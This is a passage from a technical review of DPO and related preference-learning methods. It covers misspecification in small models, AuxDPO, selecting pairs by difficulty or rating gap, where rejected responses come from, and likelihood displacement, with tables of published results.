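Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example numerically. With 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3, and five for each of the other two pairs, DPO reached θ = 0.40 and the probability of the best response fell to 0.21. With 10 comparisons for each pair, θ was −0.43 and the probability rose to 0.48. If the other two pairs have equal counts, the formula implies that DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons between responses 1 and 3 exceed about 65 per cent of the data. This threshold is the same for every β.

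In this example, the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it. Better optimisation would not help, because DPO is assumed to find the exact minimum of its loss. All three responses start out equally likely under the reference model, so the failure does not come from responses that the model rarely produces. It is also more severe than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response can become less likely but the rejected one usually falls further.

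RLHF would avoid this failure if its reward model were accurate. A small increase in θ moves probability from response 2, which has a reward of 3, to response 1, which has a reward of 2, so RLHF lowers θ. With β = 10, it would set θ to about −0.053, giving a mean reward of 2.018. The number of comparisons no longer matters once the reward model has learned the right scores. RLHF with an accurate reward model also cannot reduce the mean reward if it optimises exactly, because it can always leave the model unchanged, which incurs no penalty.

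### What soft labels can and cannot repair

With unlimited data, soft labels equal to p give the same average loss as binary ones, so DPO would reach the same θ. In the example, the true probability that response 1 beats response 3 is 73 per cent, and fitting this figure accurately moves θ to 0.1.

This problem differs from Whitfill and Slocum's objection, which concerns information that binary labels lack. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exact preference probabilities determine all the reward gaps, so the data contain enough to identify the best response. DPO still learns the wrong preference because its loss weights each pair by how often that pair appears.

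Soft labels can still reduce this error because they record the strength of each preference. Suppose annotators always chose the better response, so that the labels recorded only the direction of each preference. With the same 50, 5 and 5 comparisons and β = 1, DPO would move θ to about 1.08 and cut the probability of the best response to 0.08. With the exact probabilities as labels, θ is still positive but reaches only 0.40, and the probability of the best response falls to 0.21.

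A richer feedback format could help more by changing which pairs the dataset contains. If annotators ranked all three responses for every prompt, each pair would appear equally often, and in this example DPO would move in the right direction. Because the benefit would come from this balance, a developer could also get it with binary labels that cover each pair equally often.

Theories about the value of richer labels can exclude this problem by assumption. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proves that ratings can improve on ordinary DPO, but the proof assumes a sufficiently expressive class of policies, so its guarantee may not hold for a small model that fails this condition.

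### When RLHF wins and when DPO wins

A reward model also has limited capacity, so RLHF is not always the better choice. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO under unlimited data and exact optimisation. It scores each policy by RLHF's objective, using the true reward.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best distribution? | Result |
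|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; if one can express more, either method can win |

Their example for the second row uses the same family of policies as the three-response example, but with true rewards of r, r and 0, so responses 1 and 2 are equally good and response 3 is bad. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push θ up, comparisons of 2 with 3 push it down by the same amount, and comparisons of 1 with 2 hold it at zero. DPO therefore leaves the model unchanged, however bad response 3 is. RLHF can lower the probability of response 3 by moving θ in either direction. With r = 12, β = 1 and θ limited to between −2 and 2, RLHF would reduce it from 0.33 to about 0.12. Each pair appears equally often in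 this example, so balanced comparisons do not guarantee that DPO will improve the model.

Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which repeatedly draws new pairs from the model being trained. It also stays at θ = 0 in this example, even with a sampling method designed to make its updates resemble those of RLHF. Online DPO can do better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO in other cases, such as when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way.

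DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model, rather than the policy, has limited capacity. For example, a reward model might only be able to score response 3 as the average of its scores for responses 1 and 2. Trained on the same preferences, it gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy would find the best distribution.

A policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be misspecified. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy generates one token at a time, so the probability of each token must reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to generate them. Shi and colleagues conclude that a small reward model can sometimes be good enough, while the policy "cannot be too small". They cite Ouyang and colleagues, who paired a 6-billion-parameter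 reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. For a developer who must deploy a small model, this suggests making the reward model larger, since users never have to run it.

The same difference affects how much data each method needs. In a simplified task with two-token responses, suppose the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n training pairs, the error in the learned reward shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n for a reward model and d/n for DPO, whose target also depends on the reference model's behaviour. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many pairs for the same error, ignoring constants. The reward model achieves this rate only if its training method limits the number of features it uses, which ordinary reward-model training does not do.

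### Tests on a model with 774 million parameters

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts about safety. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Each experiment used three random seeds.

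RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward model was perfect, but worse when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was also restricted.

The case with the weak policy is particularly relevant to feedback granularity because online DPO fell behind even with perfect soft labels, meaning the exact preference probability for every pair. To make training more stable, the method labelled RLHF replaced PPO with a squared-error loss that fitted the implicit reward gap between two sampled responses to the true gap. An exact probability determines the gap, so both methods had the same information about each pair, but they penalised errors differently. DPO's loss changes little when a preference is already near-certain, whereas squared error treats an error of 1 the same whether the true gap is 1 or 10.

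A second experiment supported the prediction about data. It compared reward models and DPO models trained from the same starting point on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labelled for either general quality or safety. As the number of pairs fell, the reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

These experiments are small, and freezing layers is an imperfect substitute for using a smaller model. A half-frozen GPT-2-large keeps everything it learned in pretraining, whereas a model with half as many parameters would have learned less. But the experiments isolate the number of trainable parameters, which comparisons between separately trained models cannot do.

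### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that aims for the policy RLHF would choose without training a reward model. It adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset:

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ(x, y_w) − δ(x, y_l) )

The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express. Without a restriction they could absorb everything, and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the policy RLHF chooses. To a close approximation when β is large, these are the offsets for which

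average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over responses from π_ref = 0

In the three-response example, the gradient is 1 for response 1, −1 for response 2 and 0 for response 3, so the condition becomes δ₁ = δ₂, with δ₃ free. With θ = −0.05 and β = 10, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a shared constant. Adding offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Every pair then fits perfectly, so how often each pair is compared no longer affects the answer. In the paper's numerical test, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 both with balanced comparisons and with the unbalanced set that led DPO to the wrong preference.

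For language models, Gopalan and colleagues replaced the exact condition with a penalty calculated separately for each training batch. They trained three models in two ways. For in-domain training, they used 80 per cent of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For transfer training, they used UltraFeedback and tested on the benchmarks. They counted a pair as correct if the model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. For MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, each pair consisted of the right answer and a wrong one.

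The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the original model, with DPO before the arrow and AuxDPO after it. These are relative changes, so a rise from 49 to 77 per cent accuracy would appear as 57.1.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, transfer | RewardBench 2, in-domain | RewardBench 2, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.1 → 61.8 | 11.3 → 22.2 | 55.1 → 65.3 | −8.2 → 18.4 |
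| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6 → 45.8 | 6.3 → 12.5 | 77.2 → 86.4 | 14.1 → 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 → 63.3 | 8.2 → 14.3 | 56.0 → 66.7 | 14.3 → 32.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. IPO, a variant of DPO that uses squared error, beat AuxDPO in one, improving the 1-billion-parameter model by 14.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro after transfer training. AuxDPO's average advantage over DPO was 14.1 points for the smallest model, 12.7 for the middle one and 10.3 for the largest. This is the order one would expect if misspecification is worse in small models. However, three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and relative changes depend on each model's starting accuracy.

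The answers that the 8-billion-parameter model generated on MMLU-Pro initially scored 25.4 per cent. After transfer training, the score was 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. Although DPO raised the overall score slightly, it lowered scores in several subjects, including history (from 38.1 to 32.6 per cent) and law (from 27.3 to 23.6 per cent).

The most direct test of capacity varied the share of trainable layers in Qwen3-0.6B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 20 random seeds per setting. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable layers, but improved little beyond 75 per cent. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when training changed only the last layer or a small LoRA adapter, which fits the theory. Using LoRA to save memory may therefore make misspecification worse.

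It is less certain that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. The theory assumes far more combinations of prompts and responses than parameters, but a training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. The UltraFeedback version used here has about 340,000 pairs, so even the 0.6-billion-parameter model has more than 1,700 parameters per pair. If the gradients for the training responses are linearly independent, the model can fit every pair, at least for small changes, and only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. But the implementation for large models deliberately keeps the offsets away from zero. Some of the improvement could therefore come from another effect, such as less overfitting to the training pairs.

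AuxDPO also needs more memory in practice. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the graphics cards used about 82 GiB each, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

### No known size threshold

Large models can be misspecified too, as Gopalan explained in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), a talk about the same work. A larger model can usually represent more rewards, so the error should shrink with size, but neither theory predicts how quickly or gives a parameter count above which DPO is safe. Any such threshold would depend on the task as well as the model, because a model with few parameters can still represent a simple reward.

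The guarantee for AuxDPO is also local, because it holds when β is large enough to keep the model close to its reference, where linear approximations are accurate. In the three-response example with β = 10, the approximation puts the RLHF solution at θ = −0.050, close to the exact value of −0.053. The paper's numerical results match β = 1, where the exact solution is about −1.0, twice as far from the reference as the −0.50 that AuxDPO reached. DPO's original default of 0.1 is lower still, although what counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards. DPO's failure in the example occurs at any β and does not depend on the approximation.

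A poor result from a small model is not enough to diagnose misspecification. A more informative test would train models of several sizes on the same labels and change only how often each pair appears. If misspecification is the cause, the small models' preferences should shift more than the large models', even with enough data to make label noise negligible.

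## Which preference pairs a small model can learn from

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse, and that smaller models can use a smaller share of the data. If they are right, a weak result from DPO may come from the choice of pairs even when the labels are accurate, and a developer who cannot use a larger model may be able to improve the result by changing the pairs.

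### Measuring difficulty

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by how long a model takes to learn a pair. A pair's learned step is the earliest point in training after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a DPO loss below 0.51. They compute it only on held-out pairs, so it does not depend on when the model saw the pair. In one test they followed 300 such pairs through 40 training runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in a similar order every time.

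Finding the learned step means checking the model after every update, which takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss, which takes less. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute the DPO loss of every pair under the model that did not train on it. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three losses. This average has a correlation of about 0.93 with the learned step for each of the four models.

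They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs sorted from easy to difficult. Performance fell once training reached the difficult pairs, on both UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. Training on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent, in random order, worked about as well as stopping the sorted run early. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from sorting the rest.

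### Are difficult pairs just mislabelled?

A pair could also have a high validation loss because its label is wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40 per cent of the Argilla pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the result. Performance still dropped, but this shows only that most of the difficult labels were correct. A quarter of them could still have been wrong, because reversing them all would then have made three-quarters wrong.

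In a more informative test, they used a reward model to find and reverse individual labels that looked wrong in UltraFeedback. They measured the Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Reversing the labels raised the win rate from 12.5 to 13.1 per cent, while dropping the difficult half of the data raised it to 28.9 per cent. Wrong labels therefore seem to explain little of the harm from the difficult pairs, unless the reward model missed most of them.

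The example pairs in their appendix complicate this conclusion. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is plain and the rejected one is full of giggles and bouncing. Pairs of medium difficulty are labelled correctly but require particular skills, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. In one of the three most difficult pairs, the answer to the question is "Yes", but that response is labelled as rejected and one that begins "Oh my gosh!" is labelled as chosen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most difficult pairs are probably mislabelled.

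The "Oh my gosh!" pair also shows a weakness in validation loss as a measure of difficulty. A model trained on the rest of the data learns to avoid that tone, so it ranks this pair wrongly and the loss is high. A much larger model would probably do the same. Validation loss therefore measures both how hard a pair is to learn and how much it conflicts with the rest of the dataset.

### Difficulty and model size

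The best evidence that capacity matters comes from a comparison of Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. (The paper's introduction gives the middle size as 8 billion, but the experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model.) Gao and colleagues trained each model on the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult, measured win rates at different points and fitted a parabola to the results. The peak of the parabola gives the best share of the data to use:

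| Model size | Best share of pairs, easiest first |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 63.7% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% |
| 14 billion | 81.3% |

The three models come from one family, which removes many differences in architecture and training data, and all had supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations. But the comparison does not isolate capacity, because a larger model finishes pretraining with more knowledge and skill. The 14-billion-parameter model might benefit from the Filipino translation pair because it already knows more Filipino, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model might have room to learn the language but too little prior exposure to it. Freezing some of a single model's layers, as Shi and colleagues did, would avoid this problem. Gao and colleagues could also compare early and late pretraining checkpoints of one model. If the best share rose between checkpoints, that would show that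 knowledge matters separately from size.

The number of training steps is another possible cause. The models saw the pairs in order of difficulty, so a model that had reached harder pairs had also trained for longer, and small models might start to overfit sooner. Gao and colleagues found that changing the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the decline, which counts against this explanation, but they tested this only on the Mistral model.

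If the best share changes steadily with the logarithm of model size, it would be about 50 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter model. That is a reasonable first setting to try, but the estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from only three model sizes in one family, all with at least 3 billion parameters.

A developer may not need to measure difficulty separately for every model. Pairs that were difficult for the larger Qwen models were usually difficult for the smaller ones too, so a large model's ranking could identify some pairs to avoid when training a small model, but not those that are difficult only for the small model. A 7-billion-parameter model also gained from a ranking made with 3-billion-parameter models, though slightly less than from its own.

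### What Selective DPO gains and loses

Gao and colleagues use the finding in a method called Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the win rate over ordinary DPO from 12.5 to 28.9 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 25.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The ordinary DPO scores came from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gap.

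Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for length, rose less, from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for Mistral and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for Llama.

Dropping difficult pairs can also remove useful skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral's score fell from 40.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 30.4 after ordinary DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the loss of mathematical pairs and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6.

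### Pairs that are close in quality

A pair can also be difficult because its two responses are almost equally good. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty by the gap between the responses' ratings. This takes less computation than Gao and colleagues' measure because the ratings come with the dataset, but it gives a pair the same difficulty for every model.

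The two measures of difficulty often don't match. When Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, the gaps in GPT-4's ratings overlapped heavily across the three groups. The table shows how a pair can be difficult by one measure and easy by the other. The examples with a wide gap come from the paper's appendix, and those with a narrow gap are invented.

| | Easy for the model to learn | Hard for the model to learn |
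|---|---|---|
| Wide gap in quality | A plain correct answer against one full of giggles | A correct 15-digit sum against an incorrect one |
| Narrow gap in quality | Two correct answers, one with an unneeded greeting | Two correct proofs, one with a slightly clearer step |

A larger model might learn to do the 15-digit sum and would then benefit from that pair. It would gain little from learning which proof is slightly clearer, because the improvement itself is small.

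Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different rating gaps. The narrower the gap, the worse the model did. They suggest that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. However, the chosen response in a close pair may still be a good answer to imitate. Their method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps, starting with the widest, then uses the remaining pairs for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone. By default, it treats a gap below 0.5 as close, which covers 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs.

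The next table compares the methods on Llama-3-8B trained with UltraFeedback. All figures are percentages. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. Arena-Hard is a separate set of difficult prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (Gao) | Length-controlled (Gao) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (Pang) | Length-controlled (Pang) | Arena-Hard (Pang) |
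|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 9.4 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 8.9 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | – | – | 36.7 | 14.4 | 16.6 |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 but below ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe its gains as consistent across benchmarks. Their results also weaken the case for Selective DPO. It raised the ordinary win rate by almost 14 points but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate, which suggests that longer answers produced much of the gain. On a Llama-3-8B model that had already had extensive instruction training, Selective DPO won only 1.1 per cent of comparisons, against 20.3 per cent for DPO.

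MixDPO is very sensitive to its threshold. When Pang and colleagues counted any gap below 1.5 as close, about half the pairs were used for supervised fine-tuning, and the win rate fell from 36.7 to 2.6 per cent. The results therefore support supervised fine-tuning only for the closest pairs. They tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a smaller model might need a different threshold.

### Where the rejected response comes from

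The rejected response affects what a model learns from a pair, even when the chosen response stays the same. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that mistakes from smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the model's own mistakes. Developers often use the model's own mistakes because those seem to be the errors it most needs to unlearn.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to write code. They first trained each of these student models to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o (a form of distillation, or training on a larger model's output), then applied DPO on 24,248 new problems. In each preference pair, the chosen response was a correct GPT-4o program and the rejected one was a program that failed at least one test. For each student, only the source of the failed programs varied. The table gives the percentage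 of programs that passed all tests on 5,000 other problems, averaged over four random samples per problem.

| Source of rejected programs | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | 72B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: more fine-tuning on chosen programs | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 0.5B model | 58.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 67.3 |
| 3B model | 57.7 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Student before fine-tuning | 54.6 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
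| Student after fine-tuning | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |

For all 18 combinations of a student and a smaller Qwen model, DPO worked better with rejected programs from the smaller model than with either version of the student's own mistakes. For the three smaller students, DPO on their own mistakes was worse than training them for longer to imitate only the chosen programs.

Cai and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter student failed programs from its original version and from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy rose gradually from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent as the Llama share rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Replacing the first quarter of the programs produced just over half of that gain.

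The advantage is smaller when the student always picks its most likely next token instead of sampling. The 7-billion-parameter student then scored 60.5 per cent with rejected programs from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 58.9 per cent with rejected programs from its own original version. The 72-billion-parameter student scored 68.3 per cent with either source.

### Why a smaller model's mistakes might help

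Cai and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program is `max(xs)`. A near miss is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. DPO pushes the two programs in opposite directions, so its effects on the part they share largely cancel, and the model learns only to drop the unwanted zero. If the rejected program is `min(xs)` instead, DPO teaches the model to choose the maximum over the minimum.

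A student's own mistakes are more often near misses, and the reference model assigns them high probability. To test whether this probability matters, Cai and colleagues drew eight failed programs per problem from each source and selected either the more or the less likely ones, keeping program length similar and the share of tests passed identical. The less likely programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

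Something other than likelihood must account for most of the advantage of the smaller model's incorrect programs. Cai and colleagues selected the least likely mistakes of the original 14-billion-parameter model, which had the same average likelihood per token as randomly selected mistakes from the 3-billion-parameter model. The student still scored 59.9 per cent with the larger model's mistakes and 62.9 per cent with the smaller model's.

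Another set of tests shows that the rejected program need not answer the same problem. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.9 per cent when meaningless text of the same length replaced the rejected program, no better than with further fine-tuning. It scored 62.0 per cent with failed programs from other problems and 62.6 per cent with failed programs for the right problem. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the student away from features common in weak code, rather than from correcting particular mistakes.

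The main study included no students below 7 billion parameters. Using the 0.5-billion-parameter model's mistakes instead of the original student's added about 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter student and less than 1.5 for the two largest, so smaller students might benefit more. But a 1-billion-parameter student is close in size to the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the two models' mistakes may differ much less.

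### Gaps between models and within pairs

Cai and colleagues varied the rejected response, while *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the source of the rejected responses fixed and varied the chosen ones. It starts from the delta learning hypothesis (Geng and colleagues, 2025) that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two weak responses, even if neither is better than what it could write itself.

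Lee and colleagues tested this on mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They used responses from a 7-billion-parameter model as the chosen ones and responses from a 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones, without checking whether any answer was right. DPO on these pairs improved the Nemotron model about as much as DPO on checked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's responses made the Nemotron model worse, so those responses were useful in comparison with weaker ones even though they were poor examples to imitate.

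They call the difference in ability between the two source models the generator-level delta. To widen it, they drew chosen responses from models with up to 49 billion parameters and kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, while scores in science and coding rose steadily. However, a stronger source also makes the chosen responses better, so this design cannot show whether the wider gap or the better responses helped.

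The sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. Lee and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter judge model rate each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether each step followed from the one before, then trained on only the pairs with the largest differences. Training on the top 5,000 pairs gave about the same results as training on all 16,500, and differences in the logic between steps were the most reliable guide to which pairs to choose. However, 5,000 random pairs might have done nearly as well, so this result does not show that selection was necessary.

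The correctness of the final answer mattered less than one might expect. Lee and colleagues trained the student on every combination of correct and incorrect answers, using responses from a single 4-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics score rose from 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0, and it improved even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the student learns much of what it gains from the quality of the reasoning. But since the score rose by one or two points even with the labels reversed, the gain could also come partly from training on more mathematics of any kind.

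### Choosing pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer is training a 1-billion-parameter model to answer arithmetic questions and has three candidate preference pairs. Two use the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve cost?" The third asks for 48,217 × 90,653. The ratings and losses are invented.

| Candidate | Chosen | Rejected | Rating gap | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
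| Pens, wrong method | "Twelve pens make four groups of three, so they cost 4 × £2 = £8." | "12 × 3 = 36, so they cost £36." | 4 | 0.47 |
| Pens, both correct | "Twelve pens make four groups of three, so they cost 4 × £2 = £8." | "£8, because 12 ÷ 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8." | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Long multiplication | "4,371,015,701" | "4,371,105,701" | 4 | 0.80 |

The multiplication pair has a wide gap and a correct label, so selecting by ratings alone would keep it. But its loss is above the starting value of 0.69, which means that training on other pairs has moved the model slightly towards the wrong answer. One more pair without any working is unlikely to teach it long multiplication, so the developer should leave this pair out of DPO. If users need such calculations, examples with smaller numbers and each step written out would teach the model better. Removing the mathematics without replacing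 it could lower performance, as Gao and colleagues saw on GSM8K.

The pair with two correct answers gives DPO little to learn from. Its chosen response is still a good example, so the developer could use it for supervised fine-tuning, as MixDPO would.

That leaves the pair with the wrong method as the best candidate for DPO, since it has a wide gap and a low loss. The developer could also replace its rejected response with one of the model's own mistakes, such as "Twelve pens make four groups of three, so they cost 4 × £2 = £6." Cai and colleagues' results favour keeping the wrong-method response, because a near miss like this one repeats almost all of the correct reasoning. Since they did not test a student this small, the developer should train one copy of the model with each type of rejected response, and another on the chosen responses alone. If the last copy does just as well on new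 questions, the rejected responses are not helping.

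## What DPO does to response probabilities during training

Training on even a correctly labelled pair can make the chosen response less likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. In the earlier Moon example, responses A and B started with log probabilities of −40 and −42, and β was 0.1. The table compares the useful updates from that example with a case in which both responses become less likely.

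| Updates | log P of A (chosen) | log P of B (rejected) | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rises, B falls | −38 | −50 | 0.2 and −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −46 | −58 | −0.6 and −1.6 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

Both rows have the same margin and loss, but in the second the model is about 400 times less likely to write A than before training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss can approach its minimum if the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

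### How one update can lower both

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives what a single small update does to each response. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Apart from a shared positive factor, the changes are

change in log P(chosen) = ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

change in log P(rejected) = g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

‖g_w‖² is how much the update directly raises the chosen response. The product g_w · g_l measures how far the two responses depend on the same parameters, so that lowering one also lowers the other. If ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 25 and the product is 6, the chosen response changes by −2 and the rejected one by −19, so the gap widens by 17. The gap can never narrow for the pair in the update, because the two changes differ by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which cannot be negative. The chosen response falls only when the product exceeds ‖g_w‖²,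 which requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient.

### Where the lost probability goes

When DPO lowers the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, other responses must gain what those two lose, because probabilities sum to 1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The paper calls this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

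In their simplest experiment, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen and rejected responses were each one word. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
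| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

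Razin and colleagues explain why training a model to prefer "no" to "never" can make it produce "yes". The model scores each word by comparing its internal state with that word's vector, and DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. As a simplified example, suppose that the vectors are single numbers on a scale from negative to affirmative, with "never" at −2, "no" at −1 and "yes" at 1. Subtracting "never" from "no" gives 1, so DPO moves the state in the affirmative direction, and "yes" is further in that direction than "no".

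| Shift in the internal state | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| 1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 22 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 59 |

By DPO's measure the model improves with every row. (Real training also changes the word vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists limited model capacity among the competing explanations for displacement, crediting it to a 2024 paper by Tajwar and colleagues. The one-word experiment shows that limited capacity is not a necessary cause, since a model with 8 billion parameters hardly lacks the capacity to learn one answer to one prompt. The falls in probability do not follow model size either. For "yes" over "no", the 8-billion-parameter model lost the most and the 2-billion-parameter model the least. The three models come from different families,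 though, so the experiment shows that displacement occurs in small models but not whether small size makes it worse.

### Similar pairs and refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). Add up the internal states that the model produces at each token of the chosen response to get H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. Then

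CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This is the one-step formula with the sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. When the same three models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the probabilities of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. High scores often came from pairs with a longer rejected response, because a longer response adds more terms to the first product.

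A second experiment shows that displacement can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and generated two responses to each unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

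Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Displacement returned when the filter kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs.

The larger model lost more refusals here, so this result does not support the idea that the problem is worst in small models. A small model might still represent two responses as more alike than a large one does, which would raise its scores on the same pairs. Comparing length-adjusted scores across sizes within one model family, corrected for network width, would test this without any training.

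### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the lost probability to the downward push on the rejected response. Models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A gradient step that lowers one option's score raises every other option's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely option gains most. If the rejected option was already unlikely, the most likely option can gain probability while all the others lose it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

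The next table illustrates it with four options and one deliberately large step.

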